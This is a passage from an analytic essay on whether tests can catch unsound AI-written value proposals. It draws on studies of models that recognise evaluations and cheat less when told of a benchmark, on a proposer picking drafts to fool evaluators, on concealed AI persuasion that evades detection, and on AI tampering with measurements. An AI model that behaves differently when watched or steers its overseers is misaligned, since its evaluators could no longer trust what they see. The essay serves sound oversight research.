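Nobody can search through every possible world, and one commenter found the thought experiment too abstract for that reason. Armstrong himself thinks the size of the search matters a great deal. He imagines people facing 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect the future of humanity. These give

2²⁵ = 33,554,432

possible worlds, or a little over 33 million. He argues that so small a set is unlikely to contain a marketing world, and that it probably does contain an acceptable one, because the decisions are ones that people already consider important. By contrast, a thousand worlds picked at random would probably include no marketing worlds but no very good ones either. He guesses that finding good ones would take a search of at least a trillion, and as the search grows, so does the chance of meeting a marketing world.

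A panel that reads a dozen drafts seems very unlikely to encounter an unsound one that passes every test. If one random draft in a billion were like this, a panel that read 100 random drafts would have about a one in ten million chance of encountering one.

But Armstrong attaches an "absolutely crucial" condition to his 33 million worlds. If any of the 25 decisions are about which AIs to switch on, none of those AIs may be trying to satisfy the inspectors. A proposer that could predict evaluators well enough to select drafts before the panel meets would break that condition, because the drafts that reach the panel would not be random. The organizers might count 12 drafts when the proposer had searched thousands of possibilities, or when its training had already favored the kinds of answer people like by rewarding them.

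The objection therefore succeeds against a proposer that writes without regard to its evaluators' reactions, so limiting the search is a plausible remedy. But counting the drafts people see is a poor way to check whether anyone has limited the search.

### The proposer may not know the tests

Keeping the tests secret may not stop a proposer from tailoring its behavior to them, because recent models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

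That figure does not show how well the model can recognize a test, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would also score highly. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in a safety test and in similar situations from real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being evaluated in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. This suggests that they could often tell tests from real work, but not always.

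Hsu and Arnesen found that models' results depended more on what they thought a test was for than on whether they knew they were being tested. Their test measured whether models respected warnings that they came across during a task. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where they worked out the purpose for themselves, compared with 22.8 percent where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. All six models also did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This gives the objection some support, because a proposer that misjudged what the organizers were measuring might do badly too.

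A newer model may need less of a hint that it is being tested before it changes its behavior. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Some runs included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. Peralice called the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

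None of these studies involved drafting values, and secrecy would probably help less in that case. In a safety test, the model has to guess which behavior earns a good score, whereas the score in all four tests of a value proposal depends on whether people approve. A proposer that understood its readers well enough could write something they would like in any wording, a month later and after hearing the usual objections, without knowing which of these the organizers planned to try. The guided-reflection clause requires no knowledge of the tests. Secrecy is a better defense against a proposer that exploits a quirk of one test, such as the preferences of a particular AI critic.

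### Evaluators improve too

The argument so far has let the proposer improve while the evaluators stand still. In practice evaluators can use AI models of their own, and sometimes a better test closes a gap completely. The Rabin-Miller test, for example, catches the Carmichael numbers that fool the Fermat test. It relies on the fact that if *n* is an odd prime, only two numbers smaller than *n* leave a remainder of 1 when you square them and divide by *n*. Those two are 1 and *n* − 1. When *n* is 561, the test can turn up 67, and

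67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1

Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, the number 561 cannot be prime.

ARC sees similar room for improvement in sensors. If people can use AI to design sensors and study how they fail, the AIs that might be tampering would be up against all the other AI that people can use, rather than unaided humans. The defenders may also have an easier task, because they only need to decide whether a set of records could be the result of tampering, and they can reject anything suspicious. Evaluators of value proposals could apply the same strict standard. They also have the advantage that the draft stays the same while critics study it, so the proposer can't adjust it in response.

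Evaluators who reject everything suspicious may also reject sound proposals. They also have to keep improving. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. It also gives evidence that imperfect tests can still be useful, since models that did better on the test of respecting warnings tended to do better in real work.

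ARC's deeper worry is that the defenders, who keep strengthening their measurements, could fall behind. Their AI systems may then work well for a long time before failing suddenly and catastrophically. ARC also thinks it would be frightening to depend on the defenders staying stronger when the most capable systems all have reason to tamper with the measurements.

Mathematicians had another advantage that evaluators lack. They knew exactly what a prime was, so they could prove the Fermat test wrong about 561 by factoring it, which gave them a known error to fix. When evaluators approve an unsound proposal, they may not discover the mistake for years, and they may never discover it if the proposal has changed what people want. Better evaluators would help most with flaws that somebody eventually discovers.

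### Which premise carries the weight?

The first premise is true of value proposals, but it proves little by itself, because a simple inspection can be extremely reliable. The Rabin-Miller test, for example, takes only a few lines to write down and works on numbers hundreds of digits long. The second premise holds only if soundness depends on something that the tests miss. That is hard to deny for these four tests, because soundness depends on the guided-reflection clause, which they miss.

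The fourth premise is right that a new test becomes part of the target, but the word "only" understates how much a new test can help. A new condition can remove most of the remaining false passes, as the four independent tests did with crude persuasion in the earlier calculation. How much it helps depends on whether the proposer can meet it as easily as the old ones.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Unsound proposals that pass the tests must exist, but evaluators have little to fear from them if nothing leads the proposer to write them. If the proposer can write them about as reliably as sound ones, passing the tests is almost no evidence that a proposal is sound. Even then, most approved proposals might be sound if the proposer seldom wrote unsound ones, but that would be due to whatever made the proposer trustworthy rather than to the tests.

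Skill at predicting what evaluators will approve is the main danger because it makes the third premise more likely. Developers already reward this skill when they train models on people's ratings. Other capabilities need not have the same effect. A model could know far more economics than its evaluators without being especially likely to write drafts that fool them. A faster model could write more drafts, but that would make it more likely to fool evaluators only if something then chose among the drafts by their appeal.

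## If a proposal survives every test, what could still be wrong with it?

People who worry about false passes assume that a proposal can be unsound even if people still approve of it after a rewrite, a month's wait, a hostile critique and a blind reading. A defender of the tests might ask what is wrong with such a proposal. There is no exact definition of good values to check it against, as there is for prime numbers, and some philosophers think a value is good only because people would endorse it after enough reflection. If they are right, a proposal that survives enough reflection has no hidden fault.

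### Endorsement as the standard

In Roderick Firth's 1952 version of this idea, an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no personal stake, and is dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Moral knowledge isn't on the list, because the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know what was right. On this theory, the observer's approval makes the action right, so there is no prior rightness for the observer to detect.

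Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), put ordinary people in the observer's place. He defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He says this raises several questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Organizers who let 500 adults vote after a month and one critique have answered both questions, perhaps without noticing, and people who will live with the approved text in 2060 might want different answers.

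Christine Korsgaard gave the idea a more ambitious form in her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*. People can step back from any impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. Korsgaard argues that the answer has to come from reflection, not from discovering values in the world, because someone who claims such a discovery is only expressing confidence they already had. A desire is a reason if the person can endorse acting on it. Following Kant, she takes this to mean that the person can will the principle behind it as a law. She concludes that this test not only justifies morality but "is morality itself."

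She also draws on Francis Hutcheson, an eighteenth-century philosopher who asked how anyone could judge whether our moral sense is a good one. We can judge it by our own interests, by the good of other people, or by the moral sense itself. But nobody can ask whether something is good without taking one of these points of view.

Defenders of the tests have a strong reply to anyone who still doubts a proposal that has passed. If the doubter can state what is wrong with it, a critic can present that objection to the evaluators. If the evaluators fully understand the objection and still approve, the doubter has to explain whose standard the proposal fails and why anyone should care about that standard.

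But none of these philosophers thought that a month's wait and a critique were enough. The four tests are rough substitutes for parts of Firth's list. Delay makes evaluators more dispassionate, and reframing checks whether they are consistent. A critic gives them more facts, but only ones the critic knows. A blind panel removes any loyalty to the author. None of the tests gives evaluators a vivid sense of what living under the proposal would be like.

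### Endorsement as evidence

Moral realists think that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone would endorse. On this view, approval is evidence that something is good. Careful approval is better evidence than hasty approval, but it can still be mistaken.

Korsgaard discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's view of how much widespread agreement should count, and illustrates it with a visitor from Jupiter who hears colors. The visitor says the sky hums, and we say it is blue. Both reports turn out to be about the same wavelengths of light, so each gives us more confidence in the other. Williams doubted that ethics offers this kind of agreement. He compared a culture's values to a house and thought we should ask how well people live in it.

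Korsgaard counts this as another form of reflective endorsement, but it requires information that a vote on a text can't supply. Her example is the ideals of masculinity and femininity. People who turned against these ideals mostly complained that they were straitjackets that stunted everyone's growth, not that they were false. They knew this from living with the ideals. A panel that read a description of either ideal and then waited a month would have learned very little about how it affected people's growth.

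Agreement is also weaker evidence if everyone has the same bias. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to question whether they are a guide to what is really good. Suppose people have certain moral leanings only because those leanings helped their ancestors raise children. Five thousand evaluators who shared them would then be much like four tests with the same blind spot, and the extra votes would add little evidence.

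A defender of endorsement can answer that the origin of a value is another fact we can reflect on. Korsgaard finds this approach in David Hume, who traced moral feelings to our sympathy with other people. Since we approve of sympathy, learning where these feelings come from makes us trust them more.

Learning the origin of a feeling can also weaken it. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose late client left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a newer will that leaves it to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She feels that it would be wrong to destroy the newer will. But she has read Hume, and believes she feels this way only because such acts usually damage the system of justice. Destroying this will would be secret and do no damage, so she no longer sees her feeling as a reason to preserve it.

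None of the four tests requires evaluators to consider what led them to approve, and a blind panel hides some of that information from them. Organizers could tell evaluators, if it were true, that the proposer chose this draft from thousands because it predicted they would like it. Some evaluators would not mind, since a good draft might also be the one they liked best. Others might feel as the lawyer did. If endorsement is the standard, a proposal should pass only if evaluators would still approve of it after learning this.

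### Consequences that nobody understood

A proposed clause might read, "When two people want different things, an AI system should side with whoever would be more upset to lose." It sounds kind, and it would settle many small disputes sensibly. But two sisters who share an assistant would soon learn that the one who gets more upset gets her way. After a few years, the easygoing sister would have a good reason to get upset more often. If no critic thought of this, the clause could pass every test.

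A realist would say that the evaluators' approval was weak evidence because they had overlooked something important. Someone who treats endorsement as the standard should also object, because only informed endorsement counts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is actually a robot with no feelings. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew, so his present wish, however sincere, does not show what he would value once he had the facts.

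The philosophical reply therefore doesn't protect a proposal whose effects people have misunderstood. Correcting such misunderstandings can change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) report in *Constructive Alignment* that, in their earlier research, students' educational preferences sometimes rested on mistaken folk theories and changed when the students' understanding improved.

It is harder to say how much evaluators need to know. Firth's observer knows everything, and Carlsmith thinks people underestimate how strange such a being would be. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe", whose favorite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Carlsmith asks whether any of it is conscious, and galaxy Joe's short answer is no. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe considers a ridiculously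 severe mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

A much more capable proposer might tell evaluators that they would approve of its draft if they understood it. The proposer might be right, but evaluators who accept this claim are trusting its prediction of their endorsement and have not endorsed the draft themselves. A more modest standard is that evaluators should understand any consequence that would change their vote. Even that is hard to check, because somebody has to find the consequence first.

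### A change in values that people could not steer

The sisters' clause could also change what they care about. If both came to think that strong feelings should decide arguments, they would approve of the clause even more, and their approval in a later vote would count as a success.

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, and the later posts of *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence on the research site Alignment Forum, tries to say when a change like this is a problem. Her account looks at how the change came about, because the change itself alters the standard by which a person would judge it. She compares three people who all come to love jazz:

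- **Daniel** goes with a jazz-loving friend to a concert. He falls asleep during it but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely until he loves it, and he could stop at any point.
- **Elsa** joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.
- **Finley** watches what a recommendation system offers, sees more and more videos about jazz, and becomes obsessed.

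All three have the same new taste, so the taste can't explain why Elsa's case seems wrong and Daniel's doesn't. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. She calls a change that meets this standard "legitimate", a term from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution gained its power and how it uses it. Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the system chose them partly to make money and may have exploited a weakness for compulsive watching.

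Ammann presents this as a starting point and wants to try it on harder cases, such as parenting and education. One commenter objected that some good changes have to be hard to stop, just as stopping halfway across a hanging bridge may be more dangerous than continuing. Ammann saw the appeal of this objection but kept her standard, accepting that it would rule out some welcome changes, such as pressing a button that turned everyone in the world against war.

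This could happen to evaluators if they question the proposer over several months and gradually adopt its sense of which issues matter. It could also happen if AI systems built on one approved text influence the people who vote on the next. All four tests could miss the change, because each records whether people approve according to the values they hold when they vote. Elsa, for example, would still love jazz at a second vote a month later.

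Kanwal and Tran run into the same difficulty when they try to write down conditions for an acceptable AI system. One of their conditions is reflective endorsement, which they judge by the preferences a person has at the end of the period. A system could meet it by changing those preferences, so they add a limit on influence. It compares the person's preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention:

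Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time *t*, π is the system's behavior, π₀ is the baseline behavior, E denotes an expected value, and *d* measures the distance between the two expected values. Kanwal and Tran limit both the size of Δ at any time and its total over the period. Organizers could estimate Δ by keeping a similar group away from the proposer and comparing what the two groups care about.

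This would catch changes that a vote misses, but it measures how large a change is, not how it happened. A strict limit might stop Daniel but allow a small amount of the cult's influence. Choosing the baseline also requires a value judgment. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor. They add that leaving people alone is a poor baseline if their preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. As they describe it, Carroll and colleagues tried a rule that avoids such choices by allowing only behavior that is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran think that in practice this rule would often lead the system to do nothing.

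Ammann also worries about AI systems blocking legitimate changes. She draws on the idea of "value collapse", in which people write down or measure what they value and then stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. Schools that focus on grades, for instance, may pay less attention to curiosity. A value proposal is also a written statement of what people value, and an AI trained on it could apply it very consistently. In Ammann's example, a firm has an AI sort its job applications. A human reader sometimes learns from an unusual applicant what the firm should be looking for, while the AI keeps applying the criteria it already has. So even a fair statement of what people value this year could make it harder for them to notice next year what it left out.

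A realist can easily explain what is wrong in Elsa's case, because testimony is much less reliable once someone has tampered with the witness. Anyone who treats endorsement as the standard has more trouble, because Elsa may endorse both jazz and the methods that made her love it. Carlsmith points out that brainwashing can make its victims regard it as "seeing the light", so a process isn't ideal merely because the people it produces approve of it. Korsgaard's version of the endorsement view can explain more, since she follows Kant in thinking that a free will gives itself its own law rather than taking one from outside. On her view, it matters how the endorsement came about, and organizers can't learn that from the approval rate.

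### What does each view require of a test?

If endorsement is the standard, organizers need to know whether people voted under conditions that make their endorsement count. They could quiz evaluators on the proposal's consequences, tell them how the proposer chose it, and check that people who began to change their minds could pause or consult somebody else. Approval would settle the matter if the right conditions held, but it is hard to agree on what those conditions are. Carlsmith asks why we should trust what people think when they are calm over what they think when they are emotional, and argues that the facts alone can't tell us. Choosing the conditions already involves some of the values the procedure was supposed to find.

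If endorsement is evidence that a proposal is good, those conditions matter only because they make approval more reliable evidence, and organizers would also want evidence that doesn't depend on approval. For example, they could let a few hundred households try the sisters' clause for a year and see whether the households argued more. The organizers would still need a view about what counts as doing well, but the trial could reveal an effect nobody had predicted.

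The trial would also be useful on the other view, because informed evaluators should know its results. The two views lead to different conclusions only if evaluators see the results, understand them, haven't had their values tampered with, and approve anyway. A realist could then still say that the evaluators were wrong. In most practical disputes about a proposal, people would first have to settle whether those conditions held.

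### When several incompatible proposals would pass

Suppose that organizers meet every one of these requirements. They want a rule about when an assistant may go against a person's stated wishes in order to protect them, and there are three possible drafts:

- **Draft A:** never.
- **Draft B:** only to save the person's life.
- **Draft C:** whenever the person would otherwise seriously regret the outcome.

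Drafts A, B and C are each the first choice of a third of the evaluators. Those who prefer A would choose B over C, and those who prefer C would choose B over A, so B would beat either of the others two to one in a direct vote. For each draft, 80 percent of the evaluators would rather have it than no rule, so if the proposer offers only C, C passes. The evaluators understand it, nobody has manipulated them, and they will still approve of it next month. But by choosing which draft to offer, the proposer has decided how far the assistant may overrule people, and nobody gave it that power.

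The proposer's power grows with the length of the document. If a proposal has ten clauses, and evaluators would accept either of two versions of each in any combination, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different documents would pass. The proposer chooses which of these to submit, and a yes vote shows only that the chosen document is acceptable.

More reflection might not reduce the number to one. Carlsmith thinks that a person's values may depend on the order in which they meet facts, books and people, even if they eventually meet them all. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would do the same to them. Complete information doesn't settle whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. The altruist may be torn about how to reflect, and it would be circular to ask how they would choose to reflect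 after reflecting in the ideal way. Korsgaard's theory also leaves some room for variation, because how a person sees themselves, for example as a member of a family, a nation or all humanity, partly determines the law they can will.

Carlsmith allows that different ways of reflecting might reach the same conclusions. Even if they don't, they may agree on a lot, since hardly any of his possible future selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks. Tests can therefore rule out many terrible proposals and still leave several that people could accept. Carlsmith concludes that people then have to choose what to value, because there may be no answer to discover. If the proposer picks among the remaining proposals, it makes part of that choice for them. A realist would object instead that one of these proposals may be better than the others, and the tests don't show which one.

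Anyone who writes a first draft has some of this power, including a human committee. It would matter little if the acceptable drafts differed only slightly, or if the proposer chose among them at random. It matters much more if a proposer leans the same way on every clause and the approved text then helps train the next proposer.

Testing C alone cannot reveal whether this has happened. Compare a world in which C is the only draft that would pass with one in which A and B would pass as well. The evaluators see the same text in both worlds and have the same reasons to approve it, so

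P(C passes | only C would pass) / P(C passes | A and B would also pass) = 1

A larger panel or a longer delay would leave the ratio at 1. A critic might help by asking why the assistant shouldn't step in only to save a life, but that question would introduce draft B, and the evaluators would then be comparing two proposals. To find out what the proposer passed over, organizers need at least one serious draft that it did not select, which is a reason to bring in rival proposers.

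## Do people notice AI persuasion, and does it fade with delay or rewording?

A delay test can only catch persuasion that wears off, and a reframing test can only catch persuasion that depends on wording. A simpler safeguard is that evaluators might notice a proposer steering them and say so. Experiments with AI models and thousands of people bear on all three. Participants judged government policies, books, petty wrongs and conspiracy theories rather than value proposals, so the results are only indirect evidence of how evaluators might react.

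### How far ahead are the models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 18,978 text conversations. The researchers preregistered the studies, filing their plans before collecting data. In three of the studies, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

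The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans.

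Later, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

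The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far each group moved opinion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. These are correlations, but they fit the result of slowing the AI down.

So the models' lead seems to come mostly from speed of output, one of the three parts of the capability gap. Even without a contest between drafts, a fast proposer can benefit from its speed if evaluators can question it, because it can answer every doubt with a page of facts. Evaluators who only read a proposal are less exposed to this advantage. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

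The 2025 experiments also bear on another part of the gap, the ability to predict people's reactions. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, such as their initial opinion, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Choosing among replies helped more. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the persuading model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to work best. This added 2.3 points for two models whose weights anyone can download, and the smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9. For models that leading companies had already trained extensively, the gain was only about 0.6 points.

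That procedure selected text purely by its predicted effect on the reader, so it was a small version of the search that could lead a proposer to unsound drafts. But a model that out-argues a debater has not necessarily fooled anyone, because participants may have changed their minds after learning something true and relevant. The experiments show that an AI author could probably shift evaluators' views further than a human author could, but not whether the evaluators would then approve something they shouldn't.

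### Would evaluators notice?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". One chatbot listed the sponsored books first and described every book neutrally, while others had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored.

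| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
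| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as sponsored that were in fact sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3 percent of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported bias, but they identified the sponsored books with 80 percent accuracy.

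The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, but sponsored choices fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. People were still drawn to books they knew were advertisements. Telling evaluators that a persuasive model wrote the draft probably won't protect them much on its own.

However, when Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal what it was doing, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points. Measured against the search page, the concealed version had a little less than half the effect of the open version. The open version tailored its descriptions of sponsored books to the customer and gave rival books flat, minimal ones. The concealed version did about half as much tailoring and wrote much fuller descriptions of the rivals.

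Across the conversations, playing down the rival books with flat descriptions predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored books did. A proposer that presented three drafts could do the same by explaining its favorite at length and giving each of the others one perfunctory sentence. The presentation would contain nothing false, and rewriting only the favored draft would not reveal that the others had been played down.

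Watchful evaluators are useful even if they rarely catch anything, because a proposer that must avoid their notice has to give up some of its most effective methods. The protection is only partial, since the chatbot that concealed its persuasion still got people to choose sponsored books 18 points more often than the search page did. That chatbot was following a written instruction to be subtle, and a model trained to persuade without being noticed might lose less of its effectiveness.

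The same data give a rough idea of how much an evaluator's word is worth. Suppose a proposal passes with an evaluator who reports no bias. About 10 percent of people who used the neutral chatbot reported bias, judging by the published accuracy figures, compared with 14.6 percent of those who used the concealed persuader. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore

0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06

which happens to match the invented figures for refined persuasion in the earlier calculations. For the openly persuasive chatbot it is about 1.16. The neutral chatbot is an imperfect stand-in for a sound proposal, since it also listed the sponsored books first, and pooling many people's reports would give better evidence than asking one person. But a single evaluator who says "I didn't feel steered" has told the organizers almost nothing.

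Salvi and colleagues also tested whether participants still endorsed their choice once they knew how it had come about. Participants had first chosen between keeping their book and taking a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept the book. They then learned the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and could change their minds. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, a drop equal to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

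Most people therefore kept a choice that a persuasive AI had steered them toward. The persuasion may have had a lasting effect, but people may also have had little reason to switch, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random and these were no worse on average than the others. Similarly, a proposal that evaluators still accept after disclosure may be sound, or it may have a flaw that the disclosure didn't mention, since learning how the proposer persuaded them doesn't tell evaluators what the clause will do.

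Other ways of asking people about their experience look no better. In the 2026 debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An evaluation form that asked whether the proposer seemed honest and informative would probably reward a proposer for making many claims.

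### Does persuasion wear off?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject matter of a value proposal. The researchers recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and had them rate eight short scenes from 1, not immoral at all, to 9, extremely immoral. In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. After rating each scene, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot. For half of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the rest, it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

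The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency. It rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness, although only 26 people with follow-up data had given any rating low enough for it to do so. When 47 of the participants rated the scenes again two weeks later, the averages were 6.8 for leniency and 4.7 for strictness. Ratings of scenes the chatbot had not discussed did not change significantly.

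Two weeks later, the ratings still differed from where they had started. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over that time, but the change between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant.

Even that result is less secure than it looks. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway because some were extreme partly by chance. The paper's supplement shows a sign of this drift. Ratings of undiscussed scenes that people had first rated above 5 had also fallen by the second week. They had not fallen right after the chat, so the immediate effect is better supported than the lasting one. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a scene for five more minutes, since nobody did that without being pushed.

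The evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is also indirect. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, so the researchers inferred that they hadn't noticed the influence. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still like it. The book experiment provides better evidence because it asked participants directly whether they had seen any bias.

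Participants also said how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot's overall effect on those answers was small at first and had disappeared after two weeks. So people can change how they describe a wrong without changing what they would do about it. Organizers of a vote on values could miss this if they only ask evaluators whether they approve of a principle, and might learn more by also asking them to decide some cases.

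Larger studies show more clearly how long persuasion lasts, which depends a good deal on the subject. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked to people about a conspiracy theory they believed and responded to the particular evidence they found convincing. The conversations averaged about eight minutes and reduced belief by around 20 percent. The researchers contacted participants in one of the studies again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation.

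The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to this paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had told the journal about inconsistencies in how they applied their screening criteria. They say their findings hold in a reanalysis, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 they released corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main sample fell from 2,190 people to 2,044, but the dataset's description still reports a drop in belief of about 20 percent that lasts for two months.

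Political persuasion seems to fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained a month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o. The 2026 experiments had a follow-up after five to ten months, which was not preregistered. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

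Given these results, the delay test looks more promising than the guided-reflection clause did. Suppose that 60 percent of evaluators would approve a draft after only reading it, and that a long exchange with the proposer raises this to 80 percent. If the increase fades as the changes in political opinions did, about 8 of the 20 extra points would remain after a month, leaving approval at 68 percent. With 500 evaluators, that 12-point drop would be easy to detect.

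However, participants in the follow-ups had only their memory of a conversation, while evaluators would probably reread the proposal before voting again. If the persuasive part is in the text, rereading would expose them to it again.

### Why lasting approval is weak evidence

Organizers can conclude from the fall to 68 percent that the exchange with the proposer had a temporary effect, but not that the exchange was manipulative. If a sound draft had gained its 20 points from a fair and careful explanation, and people had forgotten the explanation at the same rate, it would also have fallen to 68 percent, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

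Lasting approval also doesn't show that the arguments were bad. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's claims in the conspiracy experiments as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Those were largely honest arguments for a correct conclusion, and their effect was still present two months later.

The delay test can distinguish bad persuasion from good only if the bad kind fades faster. This is reasonable to expect, because attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner than those they have thought through. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that the AI's long, rapid messages in their experiments may have left people little chance to question its claims, so its effect might have been expected to fade faster than that of the slower human persuaders. Instead, the AI kept about a seventh of its effect, while the humans kept about a twentieth.

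The accurate arguments against conspiracy theories outlasted the political persuasion, in which many claims were less reliable. A defender of the delay test could cite this difference, but the two sets of experiments also differed in subject, model and method. People who give up a conspiracy theory may seldom hear it defended again, whereas the news regularly covers the other side of a political question. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers would have to have the same model argue about the same subject, truthfully to some people and misleadingly to others, and test both groups again later.

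*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides part of that comparison. The researchers had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. On average, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants even rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it. This is close to what Davidson called symmetric persuasion.

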